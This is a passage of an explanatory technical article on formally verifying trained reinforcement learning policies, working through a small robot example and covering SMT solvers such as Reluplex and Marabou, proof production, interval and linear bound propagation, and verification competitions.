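# Verifying trained reinforcement learning policies with SMT solvers, abstraction, reachability analysis and probabilistic model checking

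## What it means to verify a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour over many trials to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action based on the current state. In most recent work the rule is a neural network, and researchers have trained such networks to steer robots and cars, set the quality of streamed video and help manage disease.

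Formal verification is the attempt to prove by calculation, rather than by testing, that a system has a stated property. Engineers first used it on hardware and conventional software, and since about 2017 researchers have adapted it to neural networks and trained policies. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes two possible results: a guarantee that covers infinitely many inputs, or an input on which the property fails.

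Verifying a trained policy means checking whether it meets specific requirements, for instance that a car never turns right when there is an obstacle close on its right. These requirements are narrower than a full definition of correct behavior. For a sorting routine, one can define the correct output and prove that the program always produces it. Nobody can write down the correct output of a driving policy for every traffic scene, which is why people train a network for the job. A policy that meets all the listed requirements may therefore still behave badly in ways the list doesn't cover.

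### Environments, policies and runs

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function Tr, where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ after action a. It also has rewards, and labels on the states such as "collision" or "goal". "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Many real controllers work with real-valued quantities such as speeds and angles, so the finite set of states is a restriction, and several verification methods exist mainly to get around it.

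A policy is memoryless if its choice of action depends only on the current state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, so it is a function from states to actions. A stochastic policy assigns each action a probability, written π(a | s), and samples an action from this distribution. A deterministic policy is the special case where one action has probability 1 in each state.

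When policy and environment act on each other they produce a run: a state, an action, the next state, the next action, and so on. Before anyone fixes a policy, an MDP contains open choices as well as chance. Once the policy is fixed only chance remains, and what is left is the induced Markov chain. Its probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′),

that is, for every action, how likely the policy is to take it times how likely it is to lead to s′, all added up.

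Most networks that verifiers handle are ReLU networks, which pass their input through several layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and, except in the last layer, applies the function ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which replaces negative numbers with 0. The network's output is therefore a piecewise linear function of its input. This function can bend where a unit switches between zero and a positive value, and in a large network it can have an enormous number of pieces.

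### A robot near a drop

Consider a robot on a straight track that ends in a drop. It stands at position x and falls at x ≥ 4. The action "forward" adds 1 to its position. The action "back" subtracts 1 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the wheels slip and the robot moves 1 forward instead. Its policy is a ReLU network with two hidden units, small enough to read by eye:

z(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3) − 1.

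The robot goes back when z ≥ 0 and forward otherwise. The value of z stays at −1 up to x = 1, rises through 0 at x = 2, and stays at 1 from x = 3 on. So the robot goes forward when x < 2 and back when x ≥ 2.

In the discrete version, the robot can only stand at positions 0 to 4, and it starts at 2. The policy never goes back from 0, so the effect of that action there doesn't matter. The induced Markov chain fits in a small table.

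| Position | z | Action | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | forward | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | forward | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | back | 1 with probability 0.9, 3 with probability 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | back | 2 with probability 0.9, 4 with probability 0.1 |
| 4 | – | none: the robot has fallen | 4 |

Since this policy is deterministic, each sum in the formula has a single term. Suppose a stochastic policy chose the action back with probability 0.8 and the action forward with probability 0.2 at position 2. Then both actions could take the robot to position 3, and P(2, 3) would be 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.28.

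The requirement is that the robot's probability of falling within 4 steps is at most 0.05. Without the step limit, the probability of falling would be 1, because the robot keeps returning to position 2 and each time runs the same small risk of slipping twice in a row.

### Three questions about one policy

"Is the policy safe?" can mean at least three things, and for this robot they have different answers.

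Single-decision verification checks whether the policy can choose a bad action anywhere in a given set of states. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of bad outputs, the property holds if no x in X gives an f(x) in Y. For the robot, forward is a bad action at any position from 3 up to the edge, because it takes the robot over. The network outputs z = 1 on that whole stretch, so it always chooses back, and the property holds for the infinitely many positions between 3 and 4. The only fact about the environment that the proof needs is why forward is bad. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this the step-wise problem and judge its tools the most mature in the field, partly because general-purpose verifiers for neural networks apply to it directly.

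Whole-run verification checks whether any run can reach a bad state. The robot fails this check because it can start at 2, choose back, slip to 3, choose back again, slip again and fall. Every decision in that run was the better of the two available. Marzari and colleagues similarly point out that errors can build up, so a policy that is robust at every single step can still end in a violation after many steps. A policy can also make a wrong decision in a state that no run reaches. If the wheels never slipped, the robot would shuttle between 2 and 1 forever, and no run from the start would reveal a wrong decision at position 3, though it would still be a defect of the network. Neither passing nor failing a check on single decisions therefore determines whether whole runs are safe.

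Finally, one can ask how probable a bad run is. The run just described has probability 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. Two longer runs also end in a fall within four steps. One goes back to 1 first (2, 1, 2, 3, 4), and the other recovers from its first slip (2, 3, 2, 3, 4). The probability of a fall within four steps is the sum of the probabilities of all three runs. Logicians write such requirements in PCTL, a language for statements about the probability of events along a run. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, an engineer would care more about this probability than about whether a run can end in a fall, since a fall would still be possible if a slip had probability one in a billion.

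The three questions require different amounts of knowledge. Checking a single decision requires only the network. Checking whole runs also requires knowing which moves the environment can make, but not how often it makes them. Landers and Doryab show how to get this information from an MDP by keeping every transition with a probability above zero and discarding the probabilities. Calculating the probability of a bad run requires accurate transition probabilities. If the true slip probability were 0.3 instead of the model's 0.1, the answers about single decisions and possible runs would not change, but the shortest fatal run alone would have probability 0.09 and the robot would violate its requirement. A proof based on 0.1 would still be correct for the model, but it would not apply to the robot. Marzari and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since most methods assume known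 or well-approximated dynamics, while deployed systems face disturbances and changing conditions.

Checking a whole run also takes more computation than checking a single decision, because the run calls the network at every step and each output affects the next input. According to Landers and Doryab, checking t consecutive decisions by a network with n units amounts to checking one network with t · n units, so the worst-case effort rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. For the robot's two hidden units and four steps, that means 256 combinations of active and inactive units instead of 4, which is still easy to check. For a policy with a few hundred units, there can be too many combinations to enumerate even for a single decision.

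All three questions concern safety, which Landers and Doryab informally define as nothing bad ever happening. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, for instance that a car reaches its destination. It is also a property of whole runs, but a finite part of a run can never refute it, because the good event might still happen later. Only an infinite run without the good event refutes it, and in a finite system the usual way to find one is to look for a cycle.

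### Proofs, counterexamples and "don't know"

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or a no. Soundness is essential but not enough on its own, since a program that answered "don't know" to everything would be sound. A complete verifier may take too long to be useful in practice, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in less than exponential time.

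Verifiers usually save time by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every behaviour the system can show and perhaps some that it cannot. If nothing in the set is bad, the property holds for the real system. If everything in the set is bad, the property is false. If only some of the set is bad, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never show the bad behaviours.

For example, suppose the robot must never return to position 0. It meets this requirement because it moves forward from position 1. If a verifier merges positions 0 and 1 into one region called "far from the edge" to reduce computation, it can no longer rule out a visit to 0, because the robot enters that region and the region contains 0. The verifier then has to refine the region or stop without an answer. An alarm that exists only in the merged model is called a spurious counterexample.

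A genuine counterexample is concrete evidence that the property fails, and its form depends on the property. For a single-decision property, it is one state in which the policy chooses the bad action. For a whole-run safety property, it is a run that ends in a bad state. For an upper limit on a probability, one run is generally not enough, and the counterexample is a set of runs whose probabilities together exceed the limit. The run 2, 3, 4 shows that the robot can fall, but its probability is 0.01, so it does not refute a limit of 0.05 on its own. This makes debugging harder, because an engineer can replay one bad run and see what went wrong, but it is much harder to learn from ten thousand slightly unlucky runs.

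### What test runs and rewards leave open

The obvious alternative to verification is to run the policy many times and watch for failures. Marzari and colleagues hold that such empirical validation cannot rule failures out, which is plainly right for the questions about single decisions and possible runs. If a network wrongly chose forward only between 3.40 and 3.41, tests at 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and so on would all pass. Rare events are even harder to catch. Each two-step run from position 2 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fall, so a hundred test runs have about a 37 per cent chance of showing none. If the slip probability were one in a thousand, the chance of a double slip would be one in a million, and ten thousand such runs would have a 99 per cent chance of showing no fall.

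The case against using testing to bound the probability of failure is weaker than the verification literature tends to suggest. Fifty-nine independent four-step runs without a fall would support the claim that this probability is at most 0.05, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and they would require only the robot or a good simulator, not a written-down model of the environment. The claim is statistical, so it can be wrong because of an unlucky sample. The number of runs needed also grows quickly as the limit shrinks, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs without a fall. The word "probabilistic" can mislead here, because Marzari and colleagues use it for a family that includes methods which sample and then attach a confidence level to the result. Probabilistic model checking computes the failure probability from a full model without sampling, so the only remaining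 doubt is whether the model is accurate.

A policy trained for high reward still needs to be verified, even if the reward punishes falls. Training aims at the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ], where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is an average, so it can hide the failures that a safety requirement limits. Suppose a cautious policy earns 100 in every run, while a bolder one earns 112 in nine runs out of ten and falls in the tenth, earning nothing. The bolder policy has the higher average (100.8), but its fall probability is twice what is permitted.

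Gross and Spieker go further and say that rewards "lack the expressiveness to encode complex safety requirements". They cite four earlier works for this but don't repeat the arguments. The claim may well be true of complex requirements, such as conditions on the order of events, but a reward can express the robot's fall probability. If the reward is 1 at the moment of the fall and 0 otherwise, with no discount, the expected total over four steps is exactly that probability. The more basic problem is that even a well-designed reward is a target for training, and the trained policy may not reach it. The score from training is also an average over sample runs, so it has the same limits as testing.

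### Six works in one sentence

In discussing related work, Gross and Spieker use one sentence to list six earlier works on verifying trained policies, without describing any of them. Gross's December 2025 paper, *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, lists the same six in the same way. It groups them under "classical" policies, meaning policies that run on ordinary hardware, whatever their age and whether or not they use deep learning. The paper itself is about policies that take the form of quantum circuits, where measurement and hardware noise add uncertainty to every choice of action.

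Two of the six papers come from one research group and concern computer systems and networks. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) examines policies for video streaming, cloud resource management and internet congestion control, and reports scenarios with undesirable behaviour. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) uses a solver to look for bad runs up to a chosen length. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) checks single decisions, testing whether the network always ranks one action above another on a given set of inputs. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) constructs a simpler program that can be proved safe over whole runs and that steps in when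 the network is about to do something dangerous. The network itself remains unproved. *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Policy Extraction* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2022) checks statements about the order of events along a run.

Unlike the other papers, *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) constructs a policy from a probabilistic model instead of verifying a trained network. The policy leaves several actions open in each state while keeping a guarantee.

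The sentence therefore combines works on different questions with one on a different problem. The survey by Landers and Doryab covers four of the six, all but Dräger and Jin, and sorts the field by technique into four overlapping groups: reduction to a simpler form, construction of a verified barrier (a safeguard that blocks unsafe actions), reachability analysis, and model checking. This grouping suits someone who wants to build a verifier, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to know what a result means, because the model-checking group includes both the solver-based work of Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues, which looks for a violation, and the work of Edoardo Bacci and David Parker, which bounds the probability of a violation.

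Gross and Spieker, and later Gross, choose probabilistic model checking. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) had already combined it with reinforcement learning in a software tool. Gross and Spieker argue that a new method is needed because existing ones for stochastic policies scale badly to networks with many layers and neurons. They direct this criticism at Bacci and Parker, and give no reason for preferring their method to those in the six works in the list.

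## Searching for a bad decision with an SMT solver

The work of Kazak and colleagues and of Eliyahu and colleagues relies on SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which can determine whether any input in a given range makes a neural network produce a bad output. An SMT solver takes a logical formula over numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. To check single decisions of a policy, an engineer writes the network and the violation into one formula and runs the solver on it.

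### The query

A verification query consists of the network N, a condition P on its input x, and a condition Q on its output N(x). The solver has to decide whether some x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). Q describes a violation of the property the engineer wants. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) gives the example of a small network whose output should always exceed 5, so Q is "the output is at most 5".

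If the solver returns SAT (satisfiable), it also gives a concrete input that produces the violation. UNSAT means that no such input exists, which proves the requirement for every x that satisfies P.

For the robot near the drop, P is "x lies in [2.5, 4]" and Q is "z < 0", which makes the robot go forward.

A policy with more actions usually outputs one score per action and takes the action with the best score. "The policy picks forward" then becomes a set of inequalities, each stating that forward has a better score than one of the other actions. A requirement that the policy must always pick one particular action is more awkward to check, because it is violated if any other action has the best score. With five actions, this takes four queries, one for each alternative, and the requirement holds only if all four are UNSAT.

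### Two linear pieces per unit

A ReLU unit is inactive when it outputs 0 and active when it passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Both cases are linear, so once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and the query is a list of linear equations and inequalities. Checking whether they have a solution is a linear programming problem, which the standard algorithm, the simplex method, solves quickly in practice.

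The robot's network has two units and therefore four cases.

| ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 3) | Positions x | z | Can z < 0 occur for x in [2.5, 4]? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 1 | −1 | no, x is too small |
| inactive | active | none (x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3) | – | no |
| active | inactive | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | x − 2 | no, z < 0 needs x < 2 |
| active | active | x ≥ 3 | 1 | no |

None of the four cases has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT and the robot goes back from every position between 2.5 and 4. If the engineer widens the range to [1.5, 4], the third case has solutions. One of them is x = 1.5, where z = −0.5, and the solver returns it as a counterexample.

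Each additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so n units give up to 2ⁿ linear programs. General-purpose solvers that treat each ReLU as a plain "either/or" run into this growth in practice, so they were usable only for very small networks.

### How Reluplex puts off the choice

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) modifies the simplex method to handle undecided units. (The name combines "ReLU" and "simplex".) Simplex keeps a provisional value for every variable, lets some of these values lie outside their permitted range, and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex similarly gives each unit two variables, one for its weighted input sum and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function.

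In a slightly simplified run on the robot's wider query, with x in [1.5, 4], x starts at 0, which is out of range, so the solver raises it to 1.5. The network's equations then fix the two weighted sums at 0.5 and −1.5. Both outputs are still at their starting value of 0, so z is −1, which is negative as Q requires. The only remaining error is that the first unit receives 0.5 but outputs 0. The solver sets this output to 0.5, which raises z to −0.5, and all the constraints hold. It has found x = 1.5 without splitting into cases.

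Repairing one unit can break another, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each unit and splits into the active and inactive cases only when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. It also narrows the range of each variable. If x lies in [2.5, 4], the first weighted sum x − 1 lies in [1.5, 3], so that unit must be active and only the other one can need a split. In their experiments, splitting on about 10 per cent of the units often decided all the rest. The solver also traces contradictions to their cause. If one appears eight splits deep but follows from the fifth, the solver discards the three later splits at once.

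### The ACAS Xu experiments

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system then under development for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed the best advice from an MDP whose state the aircraft observes only in part, and stored the result in a table of over 2 gigabytes. Because this was a lot of data for certified aircraft hardware, they tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. These networks are policies, but they replace a table and did not learn by trial and error. Each takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Each network has 300 ReLU units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

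Katz and colleagues first compared solvers on eight easy queries with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They then turned to ten requirements that matter for the aircraft, including the following:

| Requirement | Outcome | Total time |
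|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | violated by 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | both proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
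| Intruder near and approaching from the left: always "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | no answer for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real defect, where the network differed from the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

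This was a large step for 2017, and it gave a kind of assurance that the 1.5 million simulated encounters of earlier certification work could not. But each of these requirements concerns a single piece of advice, and Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

### Marabou, the successor

Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex from scratch. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose default mode keeps little of the original procedure. At each stage of the search, it runs DeepSoI, which adds up how far all the units are from obeying the ReLU function and tries to reduce this total to zero, partly by random moves. If it has to split, it picks the unit with the most influence on the total. Marabou also propagates bounds through the network layer by layer, and it can divide a query among several processors.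 On 745 queries from four applications, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263.

Wu and colleagues used Marabou to check a single-decision property of Decima, a learned scheduler that assigns jobs to a cluster of computers. Users should not be able to get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. They report that Marabou proved the property held for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations in some others.

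Engineers usually run several related queries, narrowing a range or splitting it into pieces each time, and more recent work tries to avoid repeating effort between them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to store each impossible combination of unit states (a conflict) and reuse it in later queries on the same network. This is valid only when the later query is at least as narrow as the earlier one. For the robot, "first unit active, second inactive" is impossible on [2.5, 4] when z must be negative, so it is also impossible on [2.5, 3]. On [1.5, 4] the same combination contains the counterexample, so a solver that reused the stored conflict would miss it. On 491 queries that arose while training a safety certificate for a spacecraft controlled by a learned policy, the method cut the average time from 84 to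 44 seconds.

NeuralSAT outperforms Marabou on ACAS Xu, the benchmark that made Marabou's predecessor known. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran several verifiers on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 90 minutes each. Marabou solved 127 in a mode that also records proofs. PICID, their extension of Marabou, solved 137, or 155 with 16 processor cores. NeuralSAT solved all 180. Marabou had come second overall in the 2023 edition of the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the seventh edition.

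### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Half of the proof is short: anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it. The other half shows that a query can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which one looks for true/false values that satisfy many clauses of three terms each. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

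y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network adds up the y of all m clauses, and Q demands that the sum equal m. The query is then SAT exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast method for every network query would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

The last step is to force the inputs, which are real numbers, to be 0 or 1. The extra units that Katz and colleagues give for this don't work, because they also allow x = 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so adding the condition that it equals zero to Q fixes the proof, and the theorem still holds.

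It makes a method that is fast on every query very unlikely, but it doesn't identify the slow queries. For the quicker of the two "directly ahead" requirements, Reluplex needed about 570 splits per network, although 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Many combinations are impossible from the start, like the second row of the robot's table. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, n units can bend the output at no more than n points, so at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations occur at more than a single point. Policies with few inputs benefit from the same effect, but to a lesser extent.

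A solver's success on one query is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. On ACAS Xu networks of identical size, checking one requirement took five minutes per network, checking another took 50 hours for a single network, and checking a third produced no answer. After nine years of engineering, solvers still often run out of time. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to compute how much each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits can change before a network with 512 hidden units may classify it differently. Even the improved Marabou finished only 185 images within the time limit. Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit for verifiers in 2021 at tens of thousands of units, typically for small ranges of input. An SMT solver is worth trying on a policy with a few hundred units and a handful of inputs, but not on one that takes camera images as input and has millions of weights.

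### Curved activation functions

Case splitting works because a ReLU has two straight pieces. Some networks instead use sigmoid or tanh functions, which are smooth S-shaped curves that no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce. Marabou 2.0 encloses such a curve between straight lines. If the solver finds a candidate that fits the lines but not the curve, it adds lines that exclude this candidate and tries again. An UNSAT result is still valid, because the lines allow everything that the curve allows. However, Wu and colleagues claim completeness only for linear and piecewise linear constraints, and with a curve the refinement may never reach an answer.

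Stochastic policies pose a similar difficulty because their networks commonly turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which uses exponentials. With two actions, "forward has a probability above 0.1" still reduces to a linear condition, namely that forward's score minus back's exceeds about −2.2. This reduction doesn't work with three or more actions.

### Rounding errors and proofs

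An UNSAT result is a theorem about real numbers, but most network verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Katz and colleagues chose floating-point arithmetic because a large query can take millions of simplex steps and exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. They state that this "does not guarantee soundness".

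In the robot example, the smallest value of z on [2, 4] is exactly 0, at x = 2, so the requirement holds with no margin and a tiny error can cause a false alarm. The engineer can check for a false alarm by running the network on the reported x. A false UNSAT is worse because it gives the engineer no input to check.

Proof-producing verifiers answer this doubt. They record the reasoning behind each UNSAT so that a separate and simpler program can check it. The record is a tree of case splits, and at the end of each branch stands a list of weights. By a result known as Farkas' lemma, whenever linear constraints have no common solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. In the third case of the robot's first query, the constraints include

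x − 2.5 ≥ 0, −z ≥ 0 and z − x + 2 = 0.

With all weights equal to 1, the left-hand sides add up to −0.5, although each must be at least 0. Once a solver has found suitable weights, checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

The difficulty with these proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits, and with it the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units. Wu and colleagues report proofs for 113 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 1.46 million branch ends in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99 per cent of these, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. Many recorded steps are unnecessary, and an algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks proofs by an order of magnitude on several benchmarks.

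PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so that an independent checker, Carcara, can verify them in exact arithmetic. It also uses the proofs during the search. From the weights in a proof, the solver identifies which splits a contradiction depends on, and then avoids that combination. On ACAS Xu, PICID with a single worker returned 95 UNSAT answers. Carcara accepted 94 of the proofs in full, and the other contained a marked gap.

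In a set of 20 queries on networks with at most 198 units, PICID answered UNSAT on one query where Marabou reported a violation, and Isac and colleagues count the UNSAT as wrong. The proof had gaps at the branches where the solver's numbers had failed an internal check, which narrowed down where the error could be. Carcara rejected two other proofs outright. Rounding can therefore make an answer wrong even on small networks, and proof checking caught the error here. NeuralSAT is fast, but only 58 of its 135 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu came with a proof that passed its checker, and that checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic.

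Some trust is still necessary. PICID handles only ReLU networks, its proofs leave out the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search starts, and nobody has formally verified Carcara. The proof also applies to an idealised network that calculates with real numbers, whereas the deployed policy rounds its results. Rounding hardly matters if z never falls below 0.5, as on [2.5, 4], but it might matter if z can reach 0.

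### Who writes P and Q

A proof checker cannot check whether P and Q express what the engineer meant. The counterexample x = 1.5 is correct, but going forward is the right decision there, because the step takes the robot to 2.5, well short of the drop. P should not have extended so far from the edge. Similarly, 35 ACAS Xu networks sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score. These networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues note that this behaviour was later judged acceptable.

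Errors that make P too narrow are harder to notice. If P leaves out a dangerous situation, an UNSAT result doesn't rule out a bad decision there. If someone swaps the limits and writes 4 ≤ x ≤ 2.5, no x satisfies P, so the solver returns UNSAT for every network.

Wu and colleagues describe an "embedding gap" between requirements, which people state in terms of roads, aircraft or jobs, and queries, which consist of inequalities over normalised numbers. VNN-LIB, a common file format that Marzari and colleagues recommend for step-wise checks, standardises the inequalities but doesn't help anyone find the right ones. For the robot, the translation is trivial because "near the edge" is a range of one variable. For a policy with camera input, nobody knows how to write "there is an edge ahead" as linear conditions on pixels. Eliyahu and colleagues chose to study computer networks partly for this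 reason. Policies there take a few expert-selected quantities as input, such as packet loss and delay, so "network conditions are excellent" becomes a short list of ranges. These policies also tend to be small, presumably because the selected inputs leave less for the neural network to compute.

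## Bounding the network's outputs and measuring the unsafe share

An SMT solver searches for a single bad input. Another kind of verifier takes the whole set of inputs at once and calculates a range for each of the network's outputs, which together over-approximate the outputs the network can produce. This usually takes much less computation than searching through combinations of unit states. A verifier that works region by region can also add up how much of the input set is unsafe, which gives an engineer more information than a yes-or-no answer.

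### Ranges, layer by layer

The simplest such method is interval bound propagation. It starts with a lower and an upper bound for each input and passes them through the network one layer at a time. A positive weight w turns the range [l, u] into [w·l, w·u], and a negative weight turns it into [w·u, w·l]. For a weighted sum, the method adds up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, then adds the constant to both totals. ReLU never decreases, so the method applies it to each bound.

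For the robot near the drop, with x in [2.5, 4] and z < 0 (forward) as the bad output, this gives:

| Quantity | Calculated range |
|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | [1.5, 3] |
| x − 3 | [−0.5, 1] |
| ReLU(x − 3) | [0, 1] |
| z = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3) − 1 | [−0.5, 2] |

A range entirely at or above 0 would prove the property, and one entirely below 0 would refute it. The range [−0.5, 2] contains values both above and below 0, so the result is undecided. The property does hold, because the true range is [0.5, 1].

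The lower limit of −0.5 combines the smallest output of the first unit, which occurs at x = 2.5, with the largest output of the second, which occurs at x = 4, but the robot cannot be in both places at once. Interval propagation loses the dependency between the two units because it treats each as if it had its own x.

The error can be enormous in larger networks. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) tested Neurify, a verifier that uses a more refined form of intervals. For one large input region, Neurify calculated an output range of width 11, but the outputs for ten million sample inputs spanned only 0.0091.

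### Splitting regions and drawing straight lines

The error shrinks as the region gets smaller. If the verifier splits [2.5, 4] at x = 3, the left piece gives z in [0.5, 1] and the right piece gives [0, 2]. Neither range contains a negative number, so the property is proved. Halving the region at 3.25 also proves it, with a lower limit of 0.25 on both sides, so the split point doesn't have to be chosen carefully. To the right of 3, where z is always 1, the calculated limits are 1 plus or minus the width of the piece, so each halving also halves the error.

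Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier calculates bounds for a region and, if they don't settle the question, splits the region and does the same for each piece. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five inputs, halving every range five times produces 2²⁵ boxes, or about 34 million. For networks with many inputs, verifiers therefore usually split on whether a unit is active or inactive, as an SMT solver does.

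Better bounds reduce the need to split. Linear relaxation encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and keeps track of how those lines depend on the input. On [2.5, 4] the robot's first unit is always active and equals x − 1. The second unit receives a value between −0.5 and 1, so its output never rises above the line that joins 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end, which is ⅔(x − 2.5). Therefore

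z ≥ (x − 1) − ⅔(x − 2.5) − 1 = (x − 1)/3,

which is at least 0.5 on the whole region. This proves the property without any split.

Any line α(x − 3) with α between 0 and 1 is a valid line below the ReLU. Setting α = 0 gives an upper limit of 2 on z, and setting α = 1 gives 1, the true maximum. The bounds are exact in this small network, but in a network with thousands of undecided units the gaps between the lines add up, and the verifier still has to split.

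The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. It tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent, and its β part uses the conditions from each split (such as "this unit is active") when computing the bounds. The calculation is mostly matrix operations, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many pieces at once. The verifier also supports sigmoid and tanh functions.

α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks, which range from the ACAS Xu networks with 13,000 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Marabou, second in 2023, does not appear in the ranking. NeuralSAT combines an SMT solver's way of learning from contradictions with calculated bounds, so the line between the two approaches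 has become blurred.

In the 2025 competition, a correct answer earned ten points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. Nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted "violated" only if the tool supplied an input that produced the violation. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

The ranking is also only a rough guide for policies, because many of the benchmarks are image classifiers. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares tools on trained policies and finds the same tendency. The tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the trained policies, bound propagation outperforms exact solvers as the number of queries grows.

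### ProVe and the violation rate

*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) considers requirements such as "if there is an obstacle close on the right, never turn right". Its tool, ProVe ("Property Verifier"), measures the share of the input region in which a policy violates the requirement. Each requirement covers a huge variety of situations, and a trained policy rarely meets it in all of them, so checking only whether a violation exists would give the same result for nearly every policy.

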